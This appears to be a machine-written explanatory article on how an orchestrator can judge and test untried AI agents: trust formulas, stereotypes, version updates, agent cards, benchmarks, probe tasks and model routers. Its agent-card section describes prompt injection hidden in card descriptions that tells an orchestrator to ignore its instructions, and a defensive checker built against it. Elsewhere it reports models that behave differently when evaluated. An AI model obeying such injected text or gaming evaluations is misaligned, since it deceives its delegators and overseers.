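# Delegating to new agents and delegating new tasks without a track record

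## What it means to delegate without a track record

Delegation means giving another person or system a task, together with the authority to carry it out. The delegator usually chooses among candidates by looking at their track records, the outcomes of their earlier tasks, but sometimes a candidate has none. For example, an AI orchestrator, an agent that splits a large job into parts and gives them to other agents, might need a German supply contract translated into English. Two agents bid for the work. One has 400 rated contract translations, 380 of them good, and asks for $100. The other has no rated jobs and asks for $60. The second agent may well be the better translator, but the orchestrator has no evidence either way.

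Researchers who study trust between software agents call this the cold-start problem. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes it to the difficulty of judging a newcomer one has never dealt with, and adds that trust and reputation models typically perform poorly in such cases. An employer faces much the same problem when reading a school-leaver's application.

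### Trust and reputation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does a task, which also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability and sets up some mechanism of trust between the parties. Unlike a program that calls a subroutine, the orchestrator delegates in this sense, because somebody will sign the English contract and answer for its contents.

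The same paper separates two words that ordinary speech runs together. Reputation is public: the verifiable history of how reliable an agent has been, which any delegator can consult. Trust is private, one delegator's degree of belief that this candidate can do this task within the stated constraints and in the spirit of the request. (The paper also calls trust a "threshold", which is a different thing. A delegator may put 0.95 on a translator and still turn it down, because a merger agreement calls for 0.99. The belief is the trust; the threshold is what the belief has to clear.)

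A good reputation may not earn an agent much trust. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. For example, 400 completed jobs could all be translations of restaurant menus. One remedy they discuss is a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill, such as legal translation. Having no reputation is also different from having a bad one. Strictly speaking, an untried agent is a candidate that the delegator has no experience with and no reports about from others. An incumbent is a candidate whose performance on this kind of task is already well known.

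### New agent, new task, or both

When a new agent bids on a familiar task, only the agent is unknown. For example, an orchestrator that has bought hundreds of contract translations knows what a good one looks like, how much damage a bad one does, and roughly how often bidders fail.

When a known agent is given a new task, its record is rich but may not apply. Suppose the orchestrator wants the incumbent translator to negotiate the indemnity clause as well. It has to decide how much 400 translations count for. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from IBM Research, a delegator that accepts only evidence from the very same task will have almost no evidence and can hardly delegate, while one that carries trust over too freely will get poor work. The paper leaves the right balance as an open question, along with the cold-start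 problem itself. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026), a proposal for marketplaces of software-engineering agents, takes a stricter position than that. It argues that competence shown in one context does not reliably transfer to another, so reputation should stay attached to the context that produced it.

When the agent and the task are both new, the difficulties compound. A delegator that has never commissioned this kind of work may be unable to tell a good result from a bad one, and would then learn little about the agent even from a finished job.

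It also matters whether other agents have track records. Burnett, Norman and Sycara, who work on trust in multi-agent systems, distinguish a single newcomer among known agents from a society in which nobody has a record yet. In the established society, the delegator can generalise from the agents it knows, for example by learning stereotypes, but it will also be tempted to choose one of them as a safe alternative to the newcomer. In the new society, it has no known agents to generalise from or to prefer. This second case can arise in practice. On 29 January 2026, the ERC-8004 protocol opened on the Ethereum blockchain, allowing anyone to register an AI agent and clients to leave feedback on it. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 registrations, which all arrived that day within 7.7 hours.

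The delegator can also be the newcomer. *Anduin* (2026), a design for a marketplace reputation system, computes the ratings a buyer sees from that buyer's own payments and the payments of other buyers who have used the same providers. A buyer that has never paid anyone therefore sees no ratings, however long the providers have been trading. A single settled payment is enough to start the process, but until then the buyer may have to rely on a curated list of approved providers.

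### How an untried agent stays untried

An agent without work produces no outcomes that would give delegators grounds to raise their estimate of it, so it continues to get no work. This can happen even when every delegator acts sensibly. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) found that most existing trust models are greedy, meaning that each delegator goes as often as possible to the most trustworthy agent it knows, which concentrates work on a few agents. In *Anduin*, a decade later, a newly listed provider still has no rating until a buyer adopts it.

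*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) models a labour market for AI agents in which some kinds of improvement come only from real jobs. An agent that gets no work would then fall behind in ability as well as lacking a track record, and the delegators who passed it over would turn out to be right. The need for real jobs is assumed in the model, not measured, and the assumption fits some agents better than others.

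Some AI delegators choose by track record. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had language models pick among Amazon sellers offering the same product. Mistral-Nemo gave more weight than its peers to ratings and to the share of positive feedback, while Llama and Qwen models of similar size gave more weight to price. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured high ratings by default, but an instruction to prioritise price raised its choice of the cheapest offer from 48.4 to 70 percent. These models are small and now old, so the more durable finding is probably that a line in the prompt can change how much a record counts.

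Evidence of the loop in live agent markets is weaker than it appears. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Of 173,473 registered agents, only 34,461, or about 20 percent, had any feedback. But most of the registrations were placeholders, and only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the chain, had both a valid registration file and a service to offer. Much of the feedback was also worthless. The paper flagged a majority of reviewers on every chain as likely Sybils, identities that look independent but belong to one party. Without those reviewers' ratings, only about 6,000 agents have any record. A delegator in this market will therefore nearly always face an agent without a usable record, but the figures do not establish whether this is because capable newcomers are locked out of work.

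*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated freight markets in which language models acted as shippers and chose among carriers. Their choices converged on a single carrier on the first day of every experiment, before the market had any history, because the models had the same preferences. Replacing the carriers' true quality with estimated ratings did not change the average concentration. Unrated entrants got work because the favourite had limited capacity, and the shipments it couldn't take went to other carriers.

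*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reason not to assume that the loop always holds. Ten simulated users sent factual questions to six AI models. Each user came to favour the models that had answered it correctly but occasionally tried another. Halfway through, a seventh model entered. When the entrant was Qwen3, the strongest of the seven on the same questions, it took 36 percent of the traffic, more than the 29 percent that its test score would suggest. When the middling DeepSeek V3.2 entered a market that Qwen3 already dominated, it got 12 percent against an expected 13. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that concentrated markets are hard to enter. The shortfall seems too small to support that conclusion, and the two runs differ in the entrant's strength as well as in concentration. The experiment supports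 the narrower conclusion that a strong newcomer can win a large share of traffic when users occasionally try other models and can tell at once whether an answer is right.

### Competence and intent

The orchestrator might worry that the untried bidder does not know German warranty law. It might also worry that the bidder will pad its bill or pass the contract to a competitor. Both worries lower the orchestrator's trust in the bidder, but they need different remedies.

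Economists call the problem of hidden ability adverse selection and the problem of hidden action moral hazard. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the value of a job depends on the agent's ability, the agent's choices and luck. The client observes neither the ability nor the choices, so it can tie payment only to the result. As an example of moral hazard in AI, they note that an agent paid by the token has an incentive to produce artificially long answers.

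A test can show whether an agent is able to do a task, but it shows much less about the agent's intent, since an agent that plans to cheat on the real job has every reason to work honestly on the test. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite experiments in which frontier models detected that they were being evaluated or tailored their behaviour to the evaluation. Deposits and penalties can make cheating unprofitable, but they don't give an agent knowledge it lacks, such as the law of warranties. Limiting how much the delegator can lose on one task reduces the harm from both incompetence and cheating. This is part of the appeal of graduated authority, where an agent's permissions widen as its record grows.

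After a failure, the delegator often cannot tell whether the cause was incompetence or malice. If the liability cap in the English text is ten times too high, that could be a mistake or a deliberate favour to the other side. Tomašev and colleagues complain that work between AI agents is currently too opaque to tell the two apart. A track record doesn't distinguish them either, because it counts both simply as failures.

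### An estimate from counted outcomes

Trust needs a number if a delegator is to compare candidates, and the simplest one comes from counting. Let r be the number of successes, s the number of failures and a the prior, the estimate of success that the delegator held before it saw any outcome. Then

trust = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Audun Jøsang's *Belief Calculus* (2006) sets the distribution's two parameters to r + 2a and s + 2(1 − a), and the mean is the first parameter divided by their sum. The prior therefore counts as two imaginary jobs with a success rate of a. When r and s are both zero, the formula gives 2a/2, so an agent with no outcomes gets the value a.

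The prior hardly matters for the incumbent after 400 jobs, with 380 successes and 20 failures. A prior of 0.5 gives an estimate of 381/402, or 0.948, and a prior of 0.8 gives 0.949. The untried bidder's estimate is the prior itself, and a single job moves it from 0.5 to 0.67 after a success, or to 0.33 after a failure.

The mean doesn't show how certain the estimate is. At a prior of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.29 for the untried bidder and about 0.01 for the incumbent. An agent with 200 successes and 200 failures also has a mean of 0.5, but its record shows that it succeeds about half the time, while the newcomer's success rate could be almost anything. The formula also assumes that all the jobs are of one kind and that the agent stays the same. If an operator swaps the model behind the incumbent's name, the record of 400 jobs applies to the old model.

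A delegator could avoid the trouble of finding a prior by adopting a blanket rule. Three suggest themselves, and all are expensive.

A delegator could refuse newcomers. Suppose the untried bidder would get 98 contracts in 100 right and the incumbent 95. Over 1,000 contracts, refusing the newcomer leads to 30 avoidable failures, and the delegator never finds out because its records don't show how the newcomer would have done. If other delegators follow the same rule, they all come to depend on the same few agents, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that failures become more correlated when the work goes to too narrow a range of agents. Always choosing the agent with the highest estimated success rate is a milder form of refusal. A newcomer whose estimate starts at 0.5 would need 18 successes in a row to overtake the incumbent, but under this rule it never gets the first job.

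A delegator could choose agents at random, which would produce evidence about newcomers but also cause more failures. If the incumbent fails 5 percent of the time and newcomers fail 40 percent of the time, a coin toss between them raises the failure rate from 5 percent to 22.5 percent. The delegator would also keep sending work to bad agents after their records showed they were bad.

Or it could rate every newcomer 0.5. This is common practice. *MiniRep* (2026), a study of how to weight the answers of language models that debate one another, includes the beta estimate among its baselines and starts it from a uniform prior, which amounts to a = 0.5. Using this rating for everyone amounts to a factual claim that half of all newcomers succeed. That is far too high for an arbitrary ERC-8004 registration and too low for a newcomer given a routine task that nearly any current model can do. A starting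 rating of 0.5 also places a new identity above an agent with a record of 0.4, which gives that agent a reason to return under a new name, a practice known as whitewashing.

*Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a ranking algorithm for AI agents that uses a more careful variant of the same idea. The algorithm gives every agent a positive prior, and the paper proves that no newcomer's score can fall to zero. This does not ensure that a delegator will choose a newcomer, because one that always takes the top-ranked agent will never reach an agent whose score is merely above zero.

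### The delegator's four options

Tomašev and colleagues list four options for an AI agent with a task: do it itself, give it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it knows fully, give it to an outside agent it already trusts, or give it to a new agent it has never worked with. The options differ in expected cost and degree of confidence. Negotiation, contracts and checking add overhead, so the paper recommends direct execution for short, low-stakes tasks with little uncertainty. However, this is safe only if the delegator has a fair idea of its own abilities, and the paper notes that current AI models tend to be overconfident.

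Suppose the orchestrator cannot translate German and has no sub-agent that can. It is left with the incumbent at 100 dollars and the untried bidder at 60. If a failed translation would cost 1,000 dollars, the incumbent's expected cost is 100 plus 5 percent of 1,000, or 150. The newcomer's is 60 plus 1,000 times its chance of failure, so the newcomer is the better choice only if the orchestrator's prior for it is above 0.91. If a failure would cost only 100 dollars, a prior above 0.55 is enough. (The sum leaves out whatever the orchestrator would learn for later contracts, which favours the newcomer.)

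None of the four options has a track record on a new kind of task. The fully known sub-agent and the trusted outside agent earned their standing on other work, and the delegator has never tried the task either. The delegator therefore has to judge all four from a prior, and the source of that prior matters a good deal.

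## Estimating an untried agent from similar agents

A delegator can often form a prior about an untried agent from experience with other agents. The new agent has visible features, such as its developer, language model, tools and certificates. If agents with the same features have done good work, the delegator has some reason to expect good work from this one. Researchers who study trust between software agents call a learned link between features and expected performance a stereotype.

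In the translation example, the orchestrator may know that the 60-dollar bidder runs on model A and has a legal glossary. It may also have hired several other agents that run on model A.

### Learning a stereotype

Burnett, Norman and Sycara proposed a way to estimate trust in an untried agent from similar agents in *Bootstrapping trust evaluations through stereotypes* (2010). Taylor, Griffiths and colleagues describe it simply in *Bootstrapping Trust with Partial and Subjective Observability* (2017). The delegator first calculates its trust in each agent it has already worked with, using the number of successes and failures and a prior of 0.5. Each agent then provides one training example, which pairs the agent's features with the delegator's trust in it.

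The delegator then fits a model tree to these examples. The algorithm, M5, splits the known agents repeatedly, each time by the feature that best separates high trust from low. It gives each final group a small regression formula instead of the single value an ordinary decision tree would assign, so features can still affect the trust estimate within a group. For example, the orchestrator's tree might first separate agents on model A from agents on model B. The formula for agents on model A might then be 0.70, plus 0.15 if the agent has a legal glossary.

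For an untried agent, the delegator puts its features through the tree and uses the result as the prior. The 60-dollar bidder gets a prior of 0.85 instead of 0.5. In the earlier calculation, this bidder was the better choice only if its prior was above 0.91 when a failed translation cost 1,000 dollars, or above 0.55 when it cost 100 dollars. The stereotype therefore justifies giving it the low-stakes contract but not the high-stakes one.

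As direct evidence accumulates, the stereotype has less effect on the trust estimate. Suppose two delegators hold priors of 0.8 and 0.5 for the same agent, which then succeeds at three jobs and fails at two. The trust formula gives (3 + 1.6)/7, or 0.66, for the first delegator and (3 + 1)/7, or 0.57, for the second. After 30 successes and 20 failures, the two estimates are 0.61 and 0.60. A wrong stereotype therefore causes most of its harm in the first few jobs, unless it is so low that the agent never gets a first job.

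One weakness is that the formula gives every stereotype the weight of two imaginary jobs, whether the delegator learned it from three agents or three hundred. That seems far too little weight for a pattern that has held across hundreds of agents.

Burnett, Norman and Sycara tested the method in a simulation with 20 delegators and 500 candidates. Each candidate followed one of five behaviour profiles. The agents worked in short-lived groups, so a delegator had little time to learn about any one partner. The researchers concluded that stereotypes can complement existing trust models and make evaluations more certain when experience and reports are scarce. The five profiles built a pattern into the simulation for the tree to learn. The results therefore show that the method can use such a pattern where one exists, but they do not establish that real agents have one.

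Taylor and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a simulated market with 100 candidates and 20 delegators. In each of 250 rounds, every agent had a 5 percent chance of being replaced by a new one. Agents therefore stayed for about 20 rounds on average, and delegators constantly met newcomers. Delegators that used stereotypes generally gained more than those that relied only on their own experience and reports about individual agents.

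Dropping a stereotype helps once better evidence exists. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Stereotypes* simulated four types of agents that combined stereotypes and past interactions in different ways. The best performers relied mainly on memory and used stereotypes as a last resort. The trust formula has a similar effect, since the prior makes up only a sixth of the estimate after ten jobs.

### Groups and patterns instead of a tree

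*Stereotrust* (2009) introduced StereoTrust, which sorts agents into explicit groups, a year before the model-tree method. *Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) gives a fuller version, in which the delegator might form one group of agents on model A and another of agents with a legal glossary. For each group, the delegator adds up the successes and failures of the members it has dealt with and calculates a trust value from the totals. An untried agent usually belongs to several groups, so the delegator averages their values, giving more weight to groups it has had more transactions with.

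The delegator chooses which features to group agents by after ranking the features by information gain, which is how much knowing a feature reduces the uncertainty about whether an agent is good. If a share p of the known agents is good, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This equals 1 when half of them are good and 0 when all or none are. Suppose five of ten known agents are good, and four of the good agents and one of the bad ones have a glossary. The uncertainty is 0.72 both among the agents with a glossary and among those without, so the glossary has an information gain of 0.28. A feature that was equally common among good and bad agents would have a gain of zero.

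Liu and colleagues argue that people can interpret explicit groups more easily than a fitted tree. However, pooling all the jobs in a group lets one busy agent dominate the result. Suppose the orchestrator has hired ten agents on model A. One succeeded at 380 of 400 jobs, and the other nine each did two jobs and failed both. The pooled record gives the group a trust value of 0.91, while the average of the ten agents' separate values is 0.32. The lower figure is the better guide for a newcomer on model A, because nine of the ten known agents failed every job. The model-tree method avoids this problem by treating each agent as one example, but it then gives equal weight to an agent with two jobs and an agent with 400.

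Liu and colleagues tested StereoTrust on data from Epinions, a website where users reviewed products and rated one another's reviews. They grouped reviewers by the product categories that interested them. Across 20 delegators and 150 reviewers, the estimates differed from the reviewers' actual average ratings by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But over 91 percent of the ratings on the site were in the top two grades, so a fixed high guess for everyone might have done about as well. The paper does not test this. The delegators had too few bad experiences to form negative stereotypes, and they overestimated the weaker reviewers.

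In a simulated version of the site, 40 percent of agents were dishonest, so delegators had more bad experiences to learn from. Honest and dishonest agents also favoured different product categories, which should have made them easier to tell apart. StereoTrust's average error was still 0.26 for dishonest agents, the ones a delegator most needs to avoid, compared with 0.13 for honest agents.

An extension called d-StereoTrust reduced the overall error from 0.18 to 0.10, the lowest of all the methods compared. It divides each group into members that mostly succeeded and members that mostly failed, then uses other agents' reports about the candidate to decide which subgroup it resembles. There are no such reports about an agent that nobody has tried, so d-StereoTrust falls back to plain StereoTrust, and the relevant error is 0.18.

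*Stage* (Şensoy, Yilmaz and Norman, 2016) looks for more complicated patterns. It represents agents' descriptions and social networks as graphs and searches for small structures that recur among trustworthy or untrustworthy agents. It then trains a regression model on these structures and uses the model's output as the prior. For example, a ring of agents that all registered yesterday and all praised one another is suspicious, even though a recent registration or praise from another agent may not be suspicious on its own. Şensoy and colleagues argue that giving every stranger the same prior leaves a system open to Sybil attacks and to whitewashing. A recurring pattern could help identify a bad agent that has returned under a new name.

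Their method did much better than well-known trust models when trustworthiness was correlated with such patterns, and no worse when it wasn't. The second result is encouraging, but a richer search also makes it easier to mistake chance patterns for real ones.

### Borrowing stereotypes

A new delegator has no known agents to learn from, but it can ask established delegators, even if none of them has dealt with the candidate. Each one applies its own model to the candidate's features and reports the resulting estimate. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the new delegator averages these estimates, along with its own if it has one, and uses the average as the prior. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013), in *Stereotypical trust and bias in dynamic multi-agent systems*, call this stereotypical reputation, which, unlike ordinary reputation, is an opinion about a type of agent.

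The delegators have to mean the same thing by the features. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a taxi's luggage space, which one customer may judge adequate and another may not. Delegators could likewise disagree about whether an AI agent "supports legal German." Taylor and colleagues propose finding candidates that both delegators have described and training a simple statistical model to translate one delegator's descriptions into the other's. In their simulation, translation made no difference when every witness could observe the candidate directly. When witnesses had to rely on the delegator's description, borrowed stereotypes lost much of their value without translation but remained as useful as before with it.

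A delegator that borrows stereotypes must also decide whose to believe. Liu and colleagues propose that an agent share a stereotype only after enough transactions to be confident in it, and they suggest setting the minimum with a statistical bound called the Chernoff bound. In a common form of the bound, an agent needs 185 transactions to be 95 percent confident that the error is at most 0.1. The borrower then scores each lender by how often its predictions are right, using the same counting formula as for trust, and asks the highest-scoring lenders.

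They tested this with ten delegators that had fewer than five interactions each. The average error was 0.124 when the delegators chose lenders by score and about 0.143 when they chose at random. Oddly, both errors are lower than the 0.18 that an experienced delegator had with its own stereotypes. Combining several lenders' views may have cancelled out some of their errors, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

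A lender may also be prejudiced. For example, it may mark down every agent from one developer, perhaps because that developer is a competitor. The 2013 paper by Burnett and colleagues extends their original method to this problem and shows that stereotyping can help a delegator detect unwanted biases in the opinions it receives. If the lender gives that developer's agents low ratings but the delegator's own results with them are no worse than with other agents, the delegator has a reason to discount those ratings. Şensoy and colleagues also use stereotypes of the witnesses to judge which reports are reliable.

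### A new version of a known agent

The agent most similar to an untried agent is usually its own previous version. Suppose the incumbent translator moves to a new underlying model. The new version has the same developer, tools and instructions, and probably many of the same strengths. The 400 old jobs are therefore useful evidence about the new version, but they deserve less than full weight because the two versions are not the same agent.

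The delegator can compromise by counting each old job as a fraction of a job. The old record has 380 successes and 20 failures. If the delegator carries over 10 percent of it, the new version starts with 38 successes and 2 failures. The table shows the estimates for several fractions with a prior of 0.5, before the new version has done any work and after a bad start of 3 successes and 7 failures.

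| Share of the old record carried over | Estimate before any new job | Estimate after 3 successes and 7 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 10 percent | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 1 percent | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If the delegator used the full record, seven failures in ten jobs would barely change the estimate. Using a 10 percent share of the record lowers the starting estimate only slightly, but gives new evidence about ten times as much weight relative to the old.

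The share of the old version's record that the delegator should count depends on how much versions usually differ, which the delegator can measure from earlier updates. Suppose success rates after past updates varied around the old rate of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation has the weight of 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² − 1 = 18 jobs, so the delegator should count the record of 400 jobs as about 18. If the standard deviation had been only 0.02, the old record would count as about 118 jobs.

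Updates sometimes make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it, because the updated model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its offline evaluations and trials with a small share of users had looked good. A delegator that judged the new version entirely by the old version's record would also have missed the problem.

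A new version can also improve on average and still fail at work that its predecessor did well. Suppose the old translator got 95 of 100 contracts right and the new one gets 97 of the same 100 right. The new version's three failures may all be contracts that the old version got right. The delegator may have learned to check the clauses where the old version made mistakes, and those checks would not catch the new version's mistakes.

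Track records in AI also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model had changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. If an agent's operator had always switched to the leading model, the agent would have been running on a new model before many delegators could collect a useful number of outcomes. Stereotypes go out of date for the same reason, so "Agents from this developer are good at contracts" may describe a model that the developer no longer uses.

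Many trust systems give old outcomes less weight or ignore those beyond a certain age. *Reputation assessment* (2018), a review of such systems by Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, notes that this works only if older outcomes are always less relevant. That assumption is reasonable when performance drifts slowly. But a change of model is abrupt, so a job done yesterday on a different model may be less informative than one done last month on the current model. The delegator should therefore record the agent's version with each outcome, and can fall back on age when the operator doesn't disclose updates.

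If the exact version has no record, the delegator can use the record of a broader category. The same review describes a system that has no experience with agents in Japan but has dealt with agents in China, and generalises from them to agents in Asia. A delegator could similarly use the record of the model's family, and then that of its developer. Each broader category adds evidence, but from agents less similar to the candidate.

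### Features that mislead

Stereotypes work only if the features they rely on are genuine. Liu and colleagues assume that an agent's profile is generally hard to forge because a third party maintains it, as eBay does for a seller's transaction history. That assumption is weak for an AI agent whose operator writes its description, because the operator can name a model the agent doesn't use or add a glossary it never opens.

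Copying a feature becomes more attractive once delegators reward it. Suppose 50 agents have a legal glossary and 40 of them are good, so an agent with a glossary has a 0.8 probability of being good. If 50 bad agents then add a glossary, only 40 of the 100 are good and the probability falls to 0.4. Liu and colleagues expect their method to discard features that are easy to forge, because such features stop separating good agents from bad. But the delegator learns that a feature has stopped separating them only by hiring the imitators. A tester's signed certificate for a particular version of an agent is harder to copy, but it is only as reliable as the test.

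Other features are genuine but have nothing to do with performance, and a small sample makes these hard to spot. If a delegator knows five good agents and five bad ones, and each agent's profile has 100 random yes-or-no features, the chance that at least one feature perfectly separates the good agents from the bad is 18 percent. A simple check is to leave out some known agents, learn the stereotype from the rest and see whether it predicts the performance of those left out. The 2018 review by Taylor and colleagues discusses using this kind of evaluation to decide how much to trust a learned model.

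The check cannot correct for how the delegator picked its known agents. The delegator hired them because they looked promising, so they may not resemble the candidates it turned away. If it hired agents on model B only when they came with strong recommendations, it will overestimate ordinary agents on model B.

A stereotype that is accurate about a group can also be badly wrong about one of its members. Suppose agents from one developer have a trust value of 0.4, but a new agent from that developer would succeed 98 times in 100. Starting from 0.4, the new agent would need 10 straight successes to reach an estimate of 0.9, while an agent starting from 0.8 would need two. A delegator that always picks the agent with the highest estimate may never choose the new agent, which then couldn't build a record of successes.

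This treatment may change how agents behave. Şensoy (2014), in *Cooperation and trust in the presence of bias*, studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in the short run by cheating but both do better over time if they cooperate. He found that one player's stereotypical bias can give the other a reason to cheat, and that bias in just one player can determine whether the two come to trust each other. In delegation, an agent that expects distrust however well it behaves has little to gain from behaving well. This matters less for an AI agent that doesn't adapt to how delegators treat it, but its operator may still respond by spending less on quality.

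### Shared faults

Agents built on the same model tend to behave alike, so a delegator can learn about one from another, but they can also all fail in the same way. If model A mistranslates a particular German warranty term, every translator built on model A may get the same clause wrong, whatever its brand.

This makes the evidence for a stereotype weaker than the number of agents suggests. If the results of n agents have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 agents on model A count as about four. A delegator that treats all 20 as independent will be too confident, especially if none of their work involved a contract with the difficult term.

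Shared faults also make one agent less useful for checking another. Suppose a translator and a checker each fail on 5 percent of contracts. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same contract 0.25 percent of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, this happens 2.6 percent of the time, about ten times as often. If their failures coincide completely, it happens 5 percent of the time, and the checker catches none of the translator's failures.

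Choosing a checker from another developer helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even with different developers and architectures. An orchestrator that hires only the strongest agents may therefore get less protection from using several developers.

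## Testing an agent before it gets real work

The performance of similar agents gives a delegator only a prior about a new one. To learn about the new agent before relying on it, the delegator can read the agent's own description, look up its scores on public benchmarks, give it private probe tasks with known answers, or run it in shadow, where it does real tasks but its output isn't used. The evidence gets stronger in that order, and usually takes more resources to gather.

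### The agent's own description

An orchestrator looking for outside agents may start with their agent cards. An agent card is a short machine-readable file that an operator publishes at a standard web address. Cards are part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could find and call one another. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes a card as containing a name, a free-text description, a list of skills with sample requests, and technical details such as accepted input formats. The orchestrator's language model reads this text and decides whether to call the agent, without a human reviewing the card.

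The operator writes the card, so it is an advertisement. The operator can sign it cryptographically, which shows who published it and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true. The 60-dollar bidder could publish a correctly signed card offering expert legal German without having that skill. *Beyond DNS* (2025) also notes that the attributes in A2A cards are self-declared. It proposes a format that supports attributes audited by third parties, though the delegator would then have to judge the auditor.

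Some operators may go beyond exaggeration and write cards that manipulate the orchestrator. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list ten kinds of manipulation. For example, an operator can hide an instruction in the description that tells the orchestrator's model to ignore its previous instructions, or can cite an unsupported accuracy figure. The researchers built a checker that uses a language model to judge cards, and tested it by inserting attacks into real cards. The best model caught 97.0 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of harmless cards. On a second set, made up of invented cards, nine models caught between 25.8 and 92.3 percent of the attacks.

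Even the best of these results would mean many false alarms if malicious cards were rare. If one card in 100 were malicious, about 63 percent of the flagged cards would be harmless. The checker also examines only the card, so it can't detect false claims that are plausible.

### Published test results

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring. Its scores are better evidence than a description, because someone other than the operator usually chose the tasks and other people can repeat the test. But published questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, and the model can then answer from memory. Suppose 30 percent of a benchmark's questions have leaked, and a model gets all of those right but only 60 percent of the rest. Its score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72 percent, but it will get only 60 percent of new questions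 right.

A benchmark score also often measures the underlying model rather than the agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model's capabilities. A model's score is therefore little help in predicting whether a translation agent built on it will email a confidential contract to the wrong party.

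Few developers publish tests of the whole agent. The Index covers 30 prominent agents and uses public information up to the end of 2025. Developers reported capability benchmarks for nine of them. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had an agent-specific system card, which is a developer's report on a system's capabilities and risks. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23.

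Developers may well have run tests that they didn't publish. Staufer and colleagues asked the companies to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Either way, an outside delegator can't use results it never sees. The 30 products were also widely used or made by major companies, so an obscure translation agent will probably have even fewer published results.

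### Certificates for newcomers

A marketplace can test newcomers itself and publish the results for all buyers. *Do digital skill certificates help new workers enter the market?* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2019) studied a voluntary scheme of this kind on an online platform for human freelancers. Certificates raised the freelancers' earnings, which the paper attributes to lower uncertainty among employers, not to better work. Most of the gain came from the value of the projects, which rose by up to 10 percent, while the number of projects rose by at most 0.03.

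This result gives only modest support to the hope that certificates will get untried agents hired. The certificates hardly changed the number of jobs freelancers got, and a freelancer who can't find a first job needs that job more than a 10 percent higher price. The certificates were also more valuable to freelancers who already had some experience. But freelancers who completed more certificates tended to be in a weaker position in the market, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workers may understate how useful certificates are.

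Kässi and Lehdonvirta suggest that stricter tests could help newcomers more. Suppose half of all new translators are good, and 90 percent of the good ones pass a test. If 60 percent of the bad ones also pass, passing raises the probability that a translator is good from 0.5 to only 0.6. If 10 percent of the bad ones pass, it rises to 0.9.

### Private probe tasks

A delegator can avoid leaked questions by writing its own test. The orchestrator has already bought hundreds of contract translations, so it can pick some that a lawyer has checked and ask the new agent to translate the German originals. Employers similarly give applicants a sample of the job. The test loses its value if the originals are on the web or the agent can access the checked translations. The orchestrator also needs to use different contracts from time to time, because an operator may keep the old ones after its agent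 takes the test.

Probes work best when the delegator can easily score them. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a program can check, with open-ended research, which needs expensive human oversight. A contract translation falls in between, since a lawyer has to read it but will usually recognize a wrong clause immediately.

### How routers admit a new model

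Language-model routers use probe tasks systematically. A router sends each incoming request to one of several models, usually the cheapest one that is likely to answer it well. Most routers are trained for a fixed set of models and need retraining when a new one appears. In *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025) propose a router that can add a new model after running it on only a small set of probes, without retraining. They call the method UniRoute in the version published in 2026.

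The router first sorts a large collection of old prompts into groups. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm called K-means then puts similar prompts together. This step needs no answers. The router next assigns a smaller set of prompts with known answers, the probes, to the same groups. The new model answers every probe once, and its failure rate in each group becomes its profile. When a real request arrives, the router finds the group that the request belongs to and chooses the model with the lowest value of

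failure rate in that group + λ × cost

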